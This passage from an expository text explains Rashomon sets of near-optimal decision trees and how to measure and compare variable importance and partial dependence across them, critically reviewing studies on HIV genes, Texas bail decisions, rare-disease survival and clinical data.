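Good trees can also rely on different variables. A hospital that wants to drop an expensive test needs to know whether a tree can be accurate without it. A researcher looking for genes linked to a disease needs to know whether a gene is useful in general or only in the one tree the software returned. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example from criminal justice, where mistakes in this kind of analysis have led to confusion and accusations of racial bias.

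### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when a variable no longer carries any information. For test F, we shuffle the F results among the patients at random, leave everything else in place, and run the patients through the same tree again. For a tree t and a variable j,

importance_j(t) = expected error of t after shuffling j − error of t on the original data.

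Half of the patients in the two-test example are positive on F, so after shuffling F, each patient has an even chance of a positive result. The expected error of the rule "F" therefore rises from 0.18 to 0.50. F-and-H still labels the 50 H-negative patients healthy, with 9 errors. The 50 H-positive patients now get either label with equal probability, which adds 25 errors on average. The expected error of F-and-H therefore rises by 0.16, from 0.18 to 0.34.

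| Rule | Error after shuffling F | Importance of F | Importance of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| H | 0.18 | 0 | 0.32 |
| F and H | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| F or H | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Of the 18 trees in the set, 17 contain a question about F, but only 13 rely on it. One of the other four has F at its root, but its labels depend only on H, so F has zero importance in that tree.

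### Model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, introduced model class reliance, the range of a variable's importance across all the good models. For a Rashomon set R,

MCR_j = [min over t in R of importance_j(t), max over t in R of importance_j(t)].

If the lower end of the range is high, every good model relies on the variable, and if the upper end is low, none of them relies on it much.

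The importance of both F and H ranges from 0 to 0.32, so the clinic can drop either test but not both. If we shuffle the two results together, so that each patient gets both results from one randomly chosen patient, each of the 18 trees has an expected error of 0.50. The pair therefore has an importance of 0.32 in every good tree. A variable whose range starts at 0 may still matter but have a good substitute.

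Fisher and colleagues contrast this with algorithm reliance, which is measured by removing the variable, training again and comparing the errors. In the example, removing F leaves the tree "H", which is just as accurate, so the algorithm reliance is zero for both tests. Retraining suits a hospital that is deciding whether to stop buying a test, while shuffling suits one that already uses a particular tree and wants to know how much an unreliable test would reduce the tree's accuracy.

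### Ranges on real data

Because TreeFARMS lists every tree, it can calculate these ranges exactly. Xin and colleagues used a ratio instead of a difference and included the leaf penalty:

reliance(t) = (error after swapping + λ × leaves) / (original error + λ × leaves).

They swapped the variable's values between the first and second halves of the data instead of shuffling at random. A ratio of 1 means the tree does not rely on the variable. Useless leaves pull the ratio towards 1. In the two-test example, the two-leaf tree "F" has an expected ratio of about 0.52/0.20 = 2.60 for test F. The four-leaf version with H at its root gives everyone the same labels as the two-leaf tree, but its ratio is about 0.54/0.22 = 2.45.

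With λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05, the COMPAS features whose importance ranges had the highest upper ends were generally those that recorded prior offences, so at least some good trees relied heavily on them. On the bar coupon data, the two features marking people in the "1 to 3" and "4 to 8" bar visit categories were notably important at both ends of their ranges, so every good tree relied on them. This makes sense because people who go to bars regularly are likely to accept such a coupon.

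Both features come from the same survey question, so shuffling one of them alone can produce a person who belongs to both categories, which is impossible. These cases may account for part of the rise in error. The COMPAS data have the same problem, because four features describe the number of prior offences. Shuffling all the features from one question together would avoid the problem.

Xin and colleagues also calculated the ranges from random samples of the trees. They found that 25% of the trees were usually enough, and that even 1% or 5% generally gave ranges close to the true ones. A sample can make a range too narrow but never too wide. If ten trees share the highest importance, a 25% sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. If only one tree has it, the chance is 25%. Sampling is therefore a risky way to find out whether any good tree can do without a variable.

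### Trade-offs between variables

The two ranges of 0 to 0.32 don't show which combinations of importance occur, because they would also fit a set in which one tree relied fully on both tests and another on neither. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) plots each good model as a point, with one coordinate for the importance of each variable. In the two-test example, the points are (0.32, 0), (0.16, 0.16) and (0, 0.32). They lie on a straight line, so a tree that relies less on F relies correspondingly more on H. If H is expensive, the clinic can pick a tree at the end of the line where H has no importance.

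The whole cloud can't be drawn when there are many variables, so Dong and Rudin project it onto two dimensions. In their experiments on criminal justice, marketing and image data, a variable's importance could differ dramatically between models of about equal accuracy. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) built similar clouds from Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the variables according to their average contributions. They applied the method to criminal justice data and electronic medical records.

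### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Ranges and clouds describe a single data set, and they can change greatly when the data change slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled 124 cases from Monk 3, an artificial benchmark, 500 times with replacement. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a good model can ignore it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that no good model can.

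The Rashomon Importance Distribution, or RID, combines the results from many resamples:

1. Draw a sample of n cases from the n original cases, with replacement.
2. List the Rashomon set for this sample.
3. Calculate the variable's importance in every tree on the list.
4. Repeat for B samples and average the resulting distributions.

For variable j and any value k, the estimate is

RID_j(k) = (1/B) × Σ_b (number of trees in R_b with importance_j at most k) / |R_b|,

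where R_b is the Rashomon set of sample b, defined with an additive tolerance. Each sample has the same total weight, so one with ten thousand good trees does not drown out one with ten.

For the original hundred patients alone, the importance of F is 0 in 5 trees, 0.16 in 8 and 0.32 in 5. The cumulative distribution is therefore 5/18 at k = 0, 13/18 at k = 0.16 and 1 at k = 0.32, and the mean importance is 0.16. RID averages these distributions over all the samples.

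The fractions count trees, so they have the same weakness as vote shares. At a tolerance of zero, adding a test G that always agrees with F cuts the share of good trees that rely on F from one half to one third, although the evidence about F has not changed.

Donnelly and colleagues prove that, for any given k, the estimate is within t of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ if

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

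An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 samples, each of which needs a new enumeration. The guarantee covers only the randomness of the resampling. If the original patients are unrepresentative, drawing more samples from them will not help.

A further theorem links RID to the process that generated the data, but it assumes that good models whose losses are distributed much like those of the true process also closely match it in the importance of each variable. This is a strong assumption. Donnelly and colleagues argue that it is realistic for linear and generalized additive models. It is doubtful for data like the two-test example, because "F" and "H" have equal scores and rely on entirely different tests.

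The researchers tested RID on four simulations with a known true process. RID separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones perfectly, as did four of the other methods. The researchers then calculated each variable's true importance on 500 new data sets and checked how often it fell within an interval calculated from a single training set. RID's intervals contained it 95% of the time, while each of the other methods in this comparison missed it almost every time for at least one variable. RID's intervals were also more stable across 50 independent data sets from each noisy simulation, with a median overlap of 0.69, where 1 means identical intervals. The median overlaps for model class reliance and importance clouds were below 0.55.

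### A gene linked to HIV

Donnelly and colleagues used RID to look for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected cells. The data covered 74,031 cells from two donors. They took all 7,307 cells with a high viral load and an equal number with a low load, and kept the 100 variables that were individually the best predictors of viral load. They then listed the near-optimal trees for 738 resamples.

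A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first. On average, it had positive importance in 78.4% of the good trees. No earlier work had connected it with HIV, but it can activate NF-κB, a protein complex known to regulate the virus. Three other genes near the top of the list were already linked to HIV, which makes the ranking more credible.

The model class reliance of LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, so in nearly every resample at least one good tree did not benefit from the gene. This contradicts the paper's claim that the result is strong evidence that LINC00486 is necessary for good models. The gene is useful to most good trees, which is a reason to study it further, but other variables can replace it. The data came from only two donors, so the result may not apply to other people. Choosing variables by their individual performance can also exclude genes that are useful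 only in combination.

Most of the 100 variables had very low importance, which matters because testing a gene's function can cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

### Variables that nobody recorded

A variable can look important only because a better one is missing from the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the FICO credit data. The share of a person's accounts that carry a balance looked important when it was the only variable, but not after the researchers added others. Their method, UNIVERSE, calculates how important a variable could be if someone also measured the missing ones.

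Suppose illness mostly follows test F in women and test H in men, but nobody recorded the patients' sex. The best model with full information would use the sub-model "F" for women and the sub-model "H" for men, each of which needs only recorded variables. If every sub-model has an error of at most e on all the patients, they all belong to a Rashomon set with an absolute threshold of e. We can therefore find the range of importance across the sub-models without knowing any patient's sex.

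UNIVERSE raises the threshold to allow for the leaf penalty and for sampling error. If there are at most C models within the threshold, the allowance for sampling error is √(ln(C/δ) / (2n)). With the 74 possible trees of the two-test example and δ = 0.1, this is 0.18 for 100 patients and 0.018 for 10,000. The final interval is

[lowest importance − τ − α, highest importance + τ + α],

where α allows for error in estimating importance. The quantity τ limits how much a sub-model's importance can differ between the group it describes and everyone else.

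To test the intervals, the researchers took four real data sets, divided each into two groups, generated the labels in each group with a different tree, and then hid the groups. On all four data sets, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%. But the researchers supplied the true values of e and τ, which a user would have to guess.

In the credit data, all near-optimal models rely on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree has an error of 0.29. If τ is zero, the interval for the score's importance reaches zero once e is 0.32. This calculation shows only that the data cannot rule out replacing the score with other features, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that other features could easily replace it. Someone would still have to find those features and test them.

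### How many trees are enough

Listing fewer trees would reduce the computation needed for all these analyses. To find out how many are necessary, Arslan and colleagues used a leave-one-feature-out test. They plotted the objectives of the trees from best to worst, removed a variable, listed the trees again, and measured how much the area under the curve increased.

In the two-test example, removing F leaves the best objective at 0.20, so comparing only the best trees would give F no importance. But removing F also leaves "H" as the only good tree, which raises the second-best objective from 0.20 to 0.51, so comparing longer lists of trees shows that F matters.

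The researchers ran the test on 29 data sets with 20 resamples each, a depth limit of 4 and λ = 0.01. They compared the rankings from short lists with those from the top 10,000 trees.

| Agreement with the top 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Top 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five variables: score of at least 0.8 | 19 data sets | 26 data sets |
| Full ranking: Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 | 5 data sets | 17 data sets |

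The paper calls the score in the first row a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared variables by the number that appear in either list. Two five-variable lists that share four variables would score 4/6, or 0.67. But all the values in the paper's table are multiples of 0.2, so they are probably the share of the five variables that the lists have in common. If so, the top 100 trees gave at least four of the same five variables on 26 data sets, and all five on 14.

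Kendall's τ compares how two rankings order each pair of variables, and a value of 0.7 means that 85% of the pairs are in the same order in both. On HTRU2, which has 57 features, the top five variables were identical but τ was only 0.21. Many of the lower-ranked variables probably matter so little that their order is close to random. A hundred trees are therefore too few to tell whether one minor variable matters more than another.

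### Bail decisions in Texas

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Rashomon sets to 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and did so in 17.5% of cases.

The researchers ran TreeFARMS separately for each magistrate, with a depth limit of 5, λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 0.01. The resulting sets contained 7 to 1,188 trees. About 18% of the decisions were "unexplainable", meaning that every tree in the magistrate's set predicted them wrongly. The researchers read the records of 100 such cases and found a reason in each, such as a form with two contradictory boxes ticked, a charge in another county, or details of the offence that the data did not include.

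After removing the unexplainable cases, the researchers fitted a single optimal tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, this tree predicted at least 85% of those decisions correctly. That overstates how closely the magistrates follow simple rules, because removing cases that every good tree gets wrong raises accuracy. For Judge 4, the best tree was right in 66% of all cases, and the later tree was right in 92% of the remaining cases, though it also had a lower leaf penalty. The researchers did not review a matching sample of explainable cases, which may contain just as many errors and omissions.

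Manchanda and colleagues switched to boosted trees to compare which variables mattered to each magistrate, and averaged three measures of importance over 100 resamples. Age was among the top 15 variables for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was African American for 12.

The choice of measure could greatly change the ranking. For Judge 6, homelessness ranked third by permutation importance but 33rd when the researchers removed it and retrained the models. The models relied on homelessness, but other variables could largely replace it, just as H can replace F in the two-test example.

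The magistrates also differed from one another. The trees for Judge 16 had an error of about 6% on that magistrate's own cases but did much worse on those of Judges 1 and 8. When two cases were similar, a single magistrate decided them the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. However, cases that look similar in the data may differ in ways the court did not record.

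### Prediction and causation

Some of these models rely on race, but this does not prove that a magistrate based decisions on it, because race may be correlated with facts that the magistrate knew but the data lacked. Low importance for race would not prove that the magistrate was unbiased either, since the models could use a defendant's postal code instead.

All the measures above describe how useful a variable is for prediction, not whether it causes the outcome. A positive blood test can be essential for predicting a disease without causing it. A cause can also have no measured importance. If every patient in a data set smokes, shuffling the smoking variable doesn't change the predictions, even if smoking contributes to the disease.

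A variable that all the good trees rely on may still be a symptom of the outcome rather than a cause, and Xin and colleagues warn against interpreting their trees as causal. UNIVERSE borrows the idea of unobserved confounding from causal inference, but it too estimates importance for prediction.

Predictive importance is the relevant measure for a hospital deciding which diagnostic tests to buy. Choosing a treatment requires evidence, ideally from a randomized trial, of what happens when someone changes the variable. For LINC00486, the next step would be an experiment that raises or lowers the gene's activity in infected cells and measures the effect on the virus.

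## Finding models that respond differently in medical data

Two models can rely on a variable to the same extent and still respond to it differently. In the two-test example, each test has an importance of 0.16 in both F-and-H and F-or-H, but the first rule classifies a patient with only one positive test as healthy, while the second classifies the same patient as ill. To compare a model with medical knowledge, a doctor needs to see how its predictions change as a measurement rises or falls.

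### Partial dependence profiles

A partial dependence profile is a model's average prediction as one variable changes and the others keep their observed values. For a model f, a variable j and a value z,

profile_j(z) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(case i with variable j set to z).

To find the profile of F-and-H for a positive F, we set F to positive for all hundred patients, leave H unchanged and average the labels, counting "ill" as 1 and "healthy" as 0. The 50 H-positive patients get the label "ill", so the average is 0.5. If we set F to negative instead, no patient gets that label, so the average is 0.

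| Rule | F negative | F positive | H negative | H positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| F and H | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F or H | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The profiles of F-and-H and F-or-H both rise by 0.5, but those of F-or-H start higher because this rule labels more patients ill.

A flat profile usually means that the model doesn't use the variable, but it can also occur when the model uses the variable in combination with another. For example, take the tree for the disease that people have when exactly one of two tests is positive. Changing one test from negative to positive for everyone reverses every label, half in each direction, so the average stays at 0.5. Both profiles are flat even though the tree depends entirely on the two tests.

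### Choosing a few contrasting models

A doctor can't study the profiles of hundreds of models. Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, introduced an algorithm called Rashomon_DETECT that picks out k models with very different profiles:

1. Choose a reference model, usually the one with the best score, and a tolerance.
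2. Keep every trained model whose score is within the tolerance of the reference model's score.
3. Calculate the profile of each model for each variable.
4. For each model not yet chosen, measure how much its profiles differ from those of the chosen models, and average the result over all variables and all chosen models.
5. Add the model with the highest average, and repeat step 4 until there are k models.

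If the set is large, a faster version compares each candidate only with the model it added last.

Step 4 needs a measure of the difference between two profiles. One option is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the integral of the squared gap between them. Kobylińska and colleagues proposed another, the Profile Disparity Index (PDI), which depends only on whether the profiles rise, fall or stay flat. For profiles g₁ and g₂ of a variable that ranges from a to b,

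PDI = 1/(b − a) × ∫ 1[sign of g₁′(z) ≠ sign of g₂′(z)] dz, from a to b.

The program estimates both slopes at a series of points and calculates the share of points where their signs differ. Suppose two models' predictions both rise as the platelet count goes from 0 to 100. From 100 to 400, one profile keeps rising and the other is flat. The signs differ over three quarters of the range, so the PDI is 0.75, even though the two profiles never slope in opposite directions.

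Kobylińska and colleagues compared the measures on eight artificial scenarios, each with 100 pairs of profiles. When both profiles rose smoothly, the PDI was 0 even if one was much steeper. When one profile was the reverse of the other, it was usually 1. The PDI did badly when a single decision tree and a linear model followed the same upward trend. It was high because the tree's profile is flat between its steps, while the Euclidean distance was fairly low. They therefore suggest using Euclidean distance for shallow trees.

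### Survival in a rare inflammatory syndrome

The researchers developed the method for a study of hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH), a rare syndrome of extreme inflammation that is almost always fatal without treatment. They had 19 variables for 101 adult patients and wanted to predict who would be alive six months after diagnosis.

They trained support vector machines, single decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting models with many different settings, rather than enumerating trees, and scored them by AUC on separate test patients. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died. The best model was a random forest with an AUC of 0.81. Five other random forests and four boosting models scored above 0.77, the cut-off for the set, but no single decision tree did. The paper refers to nine models,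 but these counts add up to ten.

Rashomon_DETECT started from the best random forest and added two boosting models. The PDI between the chosen models was highest, at more than 50%, for two variables related to blood clotting, platelet count and APTT (a measure of how long blood takes to clot).

All three models predicted lower survival for platelet counts below 20 billion per litre, where patients may bleed to death. Above that level, the random forest's profile soon flattened, while the boosting models' profiles kept changing. The researchers think these changes reflect disease activity and may not directly affect the prognosis. The models therefore disagree about platelets mostly in a range where the disagreement may matter little.

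The boosting models predicted a survival probability of 70–80% when APTT, a measure of clotting time, was normal and less than 60% when it was longer than 40 seconds. The paper argues that their profiles are better than the random forest's because a long clotting time may reflect a higher risk of life-threatening bleeding. Preferring a model that fits medical knowledge is reasonable, but doctors who choose a profile because it matches what they already believe can't also use it as evidence for that belief.

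Doctors could conclude from this study that very low platelet counts are dangerous whichever of the three models they use, but the importance of a long clotting time depends on the model and needs checking in other patients. The sample is also small. Even if all 101 patients had been test cases and half had survived, an AUC of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the tolerance, so some of the excluded models may be just as good. The best model's AUC of 0.81 is also probably too high, because the researchers picked that model by its score on the test patients.

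### Other medical data

Kobylińska and colleagues repeated the procedure on four other medical data sets: COVID, PIMA (diabetes), ILPD (liver disease) and Heart. They trained random forests and boosting models, kept those whose average AUC in five-fold cross-validation was within a tolerance, and ran Rashomon_DETECT once with each measure to find three models. The table shows the average difference between the profiles of each pair, from highest to lowest.

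| Data set | PDI of the three pairs | Euclidean distance of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.42, 0.39, 0.31 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 |
| PIMA | 0.37, 0.35, 0.13 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.04 |
| ILPD | 0.42, 0.32, 0.16 | 0.70, 0.57, 0.07 |
| Heart | 0.19, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 |

The models chosen for PIMA differed noticeably in how they used age and insulin. For Heart, the models' predictions moved in the same direction over most of each variable's range.

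A weakness of Rashomon_DETECT is that it can choose two very similar models. On ILPD, two of the three models differed from the third by 0.57 and 0.70, but from each other by only 0.07. This can happen because the method adds the model with the highest average distance from those already chosen, and a model far from the reference can have a high average even if it closely resembles the second model. The same thing may have happened in the HLH study, where the two boosting models had similar profiles for both clotting variables. A better rule would be to add the model whose distance from its nearest chosen model is greatest.

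### Applying the method to trees

The PDI doesn't work for single trees. A tree's predictions change only at its cut points, so its profile is flat everywhere else. Suppose one tree's profile jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a blood value of 50, while another's drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at the same value. Both profiles have zero slope on either side of the cut, so the exact PDI is 0, although the trees respond to the measurement in opposite ways. An estimate from a series of points can be above 0 if it includes the jump between two neighbouring points, but it approaches 0 as the points get closer together.

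Random forests and boosting models normally consist of trees, so their profiles also have steps. The exact PDI between any two models in the HLH study would therefore be 0 as well. The published values come from estimated slopes and could change if the points were closer together.

Measuring the distance between the profile values avoids this problem, but the result depends on the variable's scale. In the blood-value example, the profiles are 0.6 apart everywhere. If the measurement ranges from 0 to 100, the Euclidean distance is 0.6 × √100 = 6. If we divide the measurements by 100, the distance falls to 0.6. Variables should therefore be put on a common scale before we average their distances, or those with a wide range will dominate the average.

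Yes/no features have only two values and no slope. For categorical variables, Kobylińska and colleagues also use distances between the lists of profile values. In the two-test example, rule "F" has the profile (0, 1) for test F, and rule "H" has the profile (0.5, 0.5). The distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The distance for test H is the same, so the average is 0.71.

| Pair of rules | Distance for test F | Distance for test H | Average |
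|---|---|---|---|
| F; H | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F; F and H | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F; F or H | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F and H; F or H | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Starting from "F", the method adds "H". If the clinic asked for two models, it would get two rules that each miss 9 ill patients. It would not get F-and-H together with F-or-H, although these are as far apart as F and H and differ most in how many ill patients they miss (14 and 4). Starting from "H" would give the same two models, so to see that pair the clinic would have to use one of the combined rules as the reference or ask for all four models.

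Measures based only on direction or steepness would do even worse here. The profiles of F-and-H and F-or-H rise by the same amount for both tests, so these measures would treat the two rules as identical.

Three other details matter when the models are trees:

- **Labels or risks.** Suppose a tree splits on F and then splits the F-positive patients on H. The patients with only F positive form a tied leaf with a risk of 50%. If this leaf has the label "ill", the tree computes "F", and if it has the label "healthy", the tree computes F-and-H. The risk estimates are the same in both cases, so profiles of risk would not show that ten patients get a different diagnosis.
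- **Unused variables.** If a model lacks a variable, Rashomon_DETECT gives it a constant profile of 0. The correct constant is the model's average prediction. With zeros, the average distance between "F" and "H" would be 1 instead of 0.71.
- **Duplicates.** A second copy of a chosen tree can have a high average distance from the chosen models. It is best to keep one tree for each rule before running the method.

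Enumerating the near-optimal trees lets the method compare all of them, so it won't overlook a contrasting tree just because nobody had trained it. But the method still adds one tree at a time, so it may not find the group that contrasts most. A clinic concerned about missed illness should also directly compare how often each tree misses it.

### Sets with several kinds of model

A complete list of trees covers only one type of model. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the Rashomon set to several types at once. The name comes from CASH, "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization", which means choosing both a type of model and its settings. A CASHomon set contains every model, of any type considered, whose expected loss is within a tolerance of the best.

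The researchers considered boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines, elastic nets (regression models with a penalty on large coefficients), CART trees and GOSDT trees. They drew 8,000 random settings for each algorithm. Training a model with all of them is slow, so their program, TruVaRImp, trains some and uses a statistical model to predict the scores of the rest. It then tests the settings that would most reduce uncertainty about which models belong to the set. The threshold for belonging depends on the best score, which is unknown at the start, so the program also tracks which settings could still be the best.

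For classification, they scored models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and used a tolerance of 5%. The table shows the program's results on the five data sets with only yes/no features.

| Data set | GOSDT trees | CART trees | Boosted trees | Neural networks | Elastic nets | Support vector machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
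| COMPAS | 19 | 33 | 178 | 66 | 22 | 20 |
| FICO | 0 | 10 | 288 | 2 | 33 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 234 | 0 |
| Car Evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Monk 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

No single tree was good enough for the breast cancer set. The best model there was an elastic net, a weighted sum of features that can also be easy to read. A hospital that looked only at trees would miss a more accurate model that its doctors might understand just as well.

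Ewald and colleagues compared these CASHomon sets with sets of trees from TreeFARMS. On average, the models in the CASHomon sets had better Brier scores on separate test data. This may be partly because TreeFARMS minimises errors and the number of leaves, not the Brier score. But on Monk 2, a neural network made perfect predictions while some TreeFARMS trees did worse than giving every case the same probability, so a tree can be close to the best small tree and still be a poor model.

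The TreeFARMS sets generally had a higher Rashomon capacity, meaning their models' predictions varied more. The researchers point out that including poor models can increase this variation, so a high capacity doesn't prove that several good explanations exist. On COMPAS, however, the CASHomon set had both better scores and a higher capacity.

The two sets also differed in how much their models relied on particular features. On COMPAS, the feature for having no prior offences had either almost no importance or almost the highest importance of any feature in most TreeFARMS trees. In many models in the CASHomon set, its importance was between 25% and 60% of the highest. This is probably because several features describe prior offences, and a small tree has room for only one or two of them, while a larger model can use them all. If so, the all-or-nothing pattern comes from the small size of the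 trees and not from anything about reoffending.

### Comparing explanations in a clinical study

In *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing*, Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani (2026) asked whether their best models gave the same explanation. They surveyed 1,600 adults from 16 areas of informal settlements in Pune, India, and trained ten kinds of model to predict poor wellbeing, anxiety and insomnia. They compared three kinds of boosted trees using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

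The rankings of the 18 variables were similar, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.95. Individual variables could still differ widely in rank, as these ranks for poor wellbeing show.

| Variable | LightGBM | XGBoost | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled occupation | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint family | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Working hours | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Chronic illness | 9 | 3 | 5 |

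According to the paper, all three models had the same top variable for each outcome, but its tables show this only for poor wellbeing. For anxiety, gradient boosting ranked a family history of mental illness above sleep. For insomnia, XGBoost ranked participation in social groups above working hours.

The three models differed in accuracy, although the paper calls them statistically near-equivalent. LightGBM was significantly better than the other two for every outcome, except that its advantage over XGBoost for anxiety could have been due to chance. For poor wellbeing, a random forest had a slightly higher AUC than gradient boosting, even though the paper counts gradient boosting among the top three tree-based models.

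The data themselves are a more serious problem. Groups of the 16 areas had strikingly similar statistics, and some variables correlated much more strongly with the outcomes than in other studies. Deshmukh and colleagues tested each model on an area left out of the training data, but that data still included two or three areas that resembled it. If this pattern comes from how the survey was carried out, all three models could have learned it, and their explanations would agree for the wrong reason. The researchers acknowledge that the models need testing on a different population before anyone uses them.

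### Correlated variables

Like permutation importance, a partial dependence profile can depend heavily on rare or impossible combinations when variables are correlated. In the two-test example, F and H agree for 80 of the 100 patients. Setting F to positive for everyone creates 50 patients with a positive F and a negative H, although only 10 such patients exist. The profile of the rule F-and-H at a positive F is therefore 0.5, but among the 50 patients whose F is actually positive, the rule labels 40 ill, a proportion of 0.8.

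Averaging over only the real F-positive patients creates a different problem, because it would make rule "H" seem to depend on test F. H doesn't use F, but it labels 80% of F-positive patients ill and only 20% of F-negative ones.

Kobylińska and colleagues mention accumulated local effects as an alternative for continuous measurements. This method divides a variable's range into short intervals. For the cases in each interval, it measures the average change in the prediction when the variable moves from one end of the interval to the other, then adds up these averages across intervals. Each case's value changes only slightly, so the method is less likely to create impossible patients. A single tree's prediction can change only in intervals that contain a cut, so the choice of intervals matters.

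Correlation also makes it harder to interpret disagreement between models. If a low platelet count and a long clotting time often occur together, one model may respond mainly to platelets and another mainly to clotting time. Their profiles would differ even if both models classified the same patients as at risk. Comparing predictions for individual patients would show whether the classifications match.

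### Whether agreement is a reason for trust

If good models trained on the same data respond differently to a variable, the data and the chosen tolerance don't determine how that variable affects the prediction. Similar responses are weaker evidence about the variable's effect, because the models may share a flaw.

Models trained on the same data can agree because the data are misleading. In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) trained 100 random forests on resampled answers from 34,646 adults, whom a Brazilian laboratory had recruited through Instagram and Facebook. The predicted risk of symptoms was highest in the early morning. Cavus and colleagues argue that a consistent profile across all the models is strong evidence of a real biological or psychological trend. But people who answer a questionnaire at four in the morning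 may be awake because they are anxious. The forests' agreement can't rule this out, because all 100 were trained on answers from the same volunteers.

The models may also be too similar. Those forests all came from one algorithm, and the researchers did not use a performance tolerance to define the set. Resampling such a large data set changes it only slightly, so the forests would probably have similar profiles even if another kind of model fitted equally well with a different profile. An enumerated set of trees is better here because it includes every tree within the tolerance, but the CASHomon results show that other kinds of model can still lead to different conclusions.

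Averaging can make models appear to agree more than they do. In the two-test example, the average profile of the 18 trees for test F rises from 0.25 to 0.75. None of the four rules has this profile, and five of the trees don't respond to F. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, average the profiles of near-optimal models and draw a confidence band around the average. They tested this method on 35 regression data sets with at most about 20 models each. In 15 of the 29 sets with reported results, the band contained less than 70% of the best model's profile.

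They also found that the band contained less of the best model's profile when a larger share of the models was near-optimal. They attribute this to greater variety among the models, but the band shows the uncertainty of the average, so it tends to narrow as the number of models grows, even if the models remain just as different. With only two models, the band normally covers both profiles, including the best model's. Plotting the highest and lowest profiles at each value would show the disagreement more directly.

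The number of cases matters too. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared the SHAP explanations of the three best models on each of five data sets as they added training cases. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 cases and became more similar with more data. The HLH study had only 101 patients, so another sample might have produced different profiles.

Doctors should therefore check a profile on patients from another hospital before relying on it. For HLH, they could compare six-month survival in patients with clotting times above and below 40 seconds. This would test whether the pattern in the boosting models also occurs elsewhere, but not whether shortening the clotting time would help patients survive.

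## Choosing a tree and checking the choice

A clinic that has listed its near-optimal trees still has to pick one. They all fit the training data about equally well, so the clinic has to choose on other grounds, such as the price of a test, the harm of a missed illness, or what doctors know about the disease.

### Narrowing the list

The choice usually takes four steps:

1. Keep only the smallest tree for each rule.
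2. Apply requirements about the trees themselves, such as variables they must or must not use, a maximum number of leaves, and the direction in which a variable may change the label.
3. Score the remaining trees on a second criterion, such as the number of missed illnesses.
4. Show a handful of the best trees to people who know the subject, along with the cases on which those trees disagree.

Xin and colleagues tried filters of this kind on Monk 2, an artificial data set of robots. They asked for the five smallest trees with accuracy above 70%, and for trees that split on whether the robot's head is square but not on whether it is round or the jacket is red. The five smallest trees were still diverse.

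A filter has to match its purpose. If the clinic in the two-test example wants to stop buying test H, it must exclude every tree with a question about H, which leaves only the two-leaf tree "F". If it only wants H to have no effect on the diagnosis, it can keep all five trees that compute "F".

To check the direction of a test's effect, the clinic can require that changing a result from negative to positive never changes the label from ill to healthy. It should check this for every combination of the other results, because an average such as a partial dependence profile can hide a reversal in a small group. All 18 trees meet this requirement for both tests. As *Falling Trees* (2026) points out, the listing programs don't constrain the risks in the leaves, so a user who wants those risks in a certain order has to check that afterwards.

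### Browsing the trees in TimberTrek

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive display for this work, which shows the whole set of trees as concentric rings. The innermost ring contains the possible first questions, the next ring contains the questions that can follow them, and so on outwards. Larger segments represent more trees. Each variable has its own colour, with different shades for different cut points.

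Clicking a segment shows only the trees that continue from that question. A search panel filters trees by accuracy, depth, variables and the smallest number of cases in any leaf. The user can open several trees side by side and make each branch's width proportional to the number of cases that follow it. The user can also bookmark trees and attach comments.

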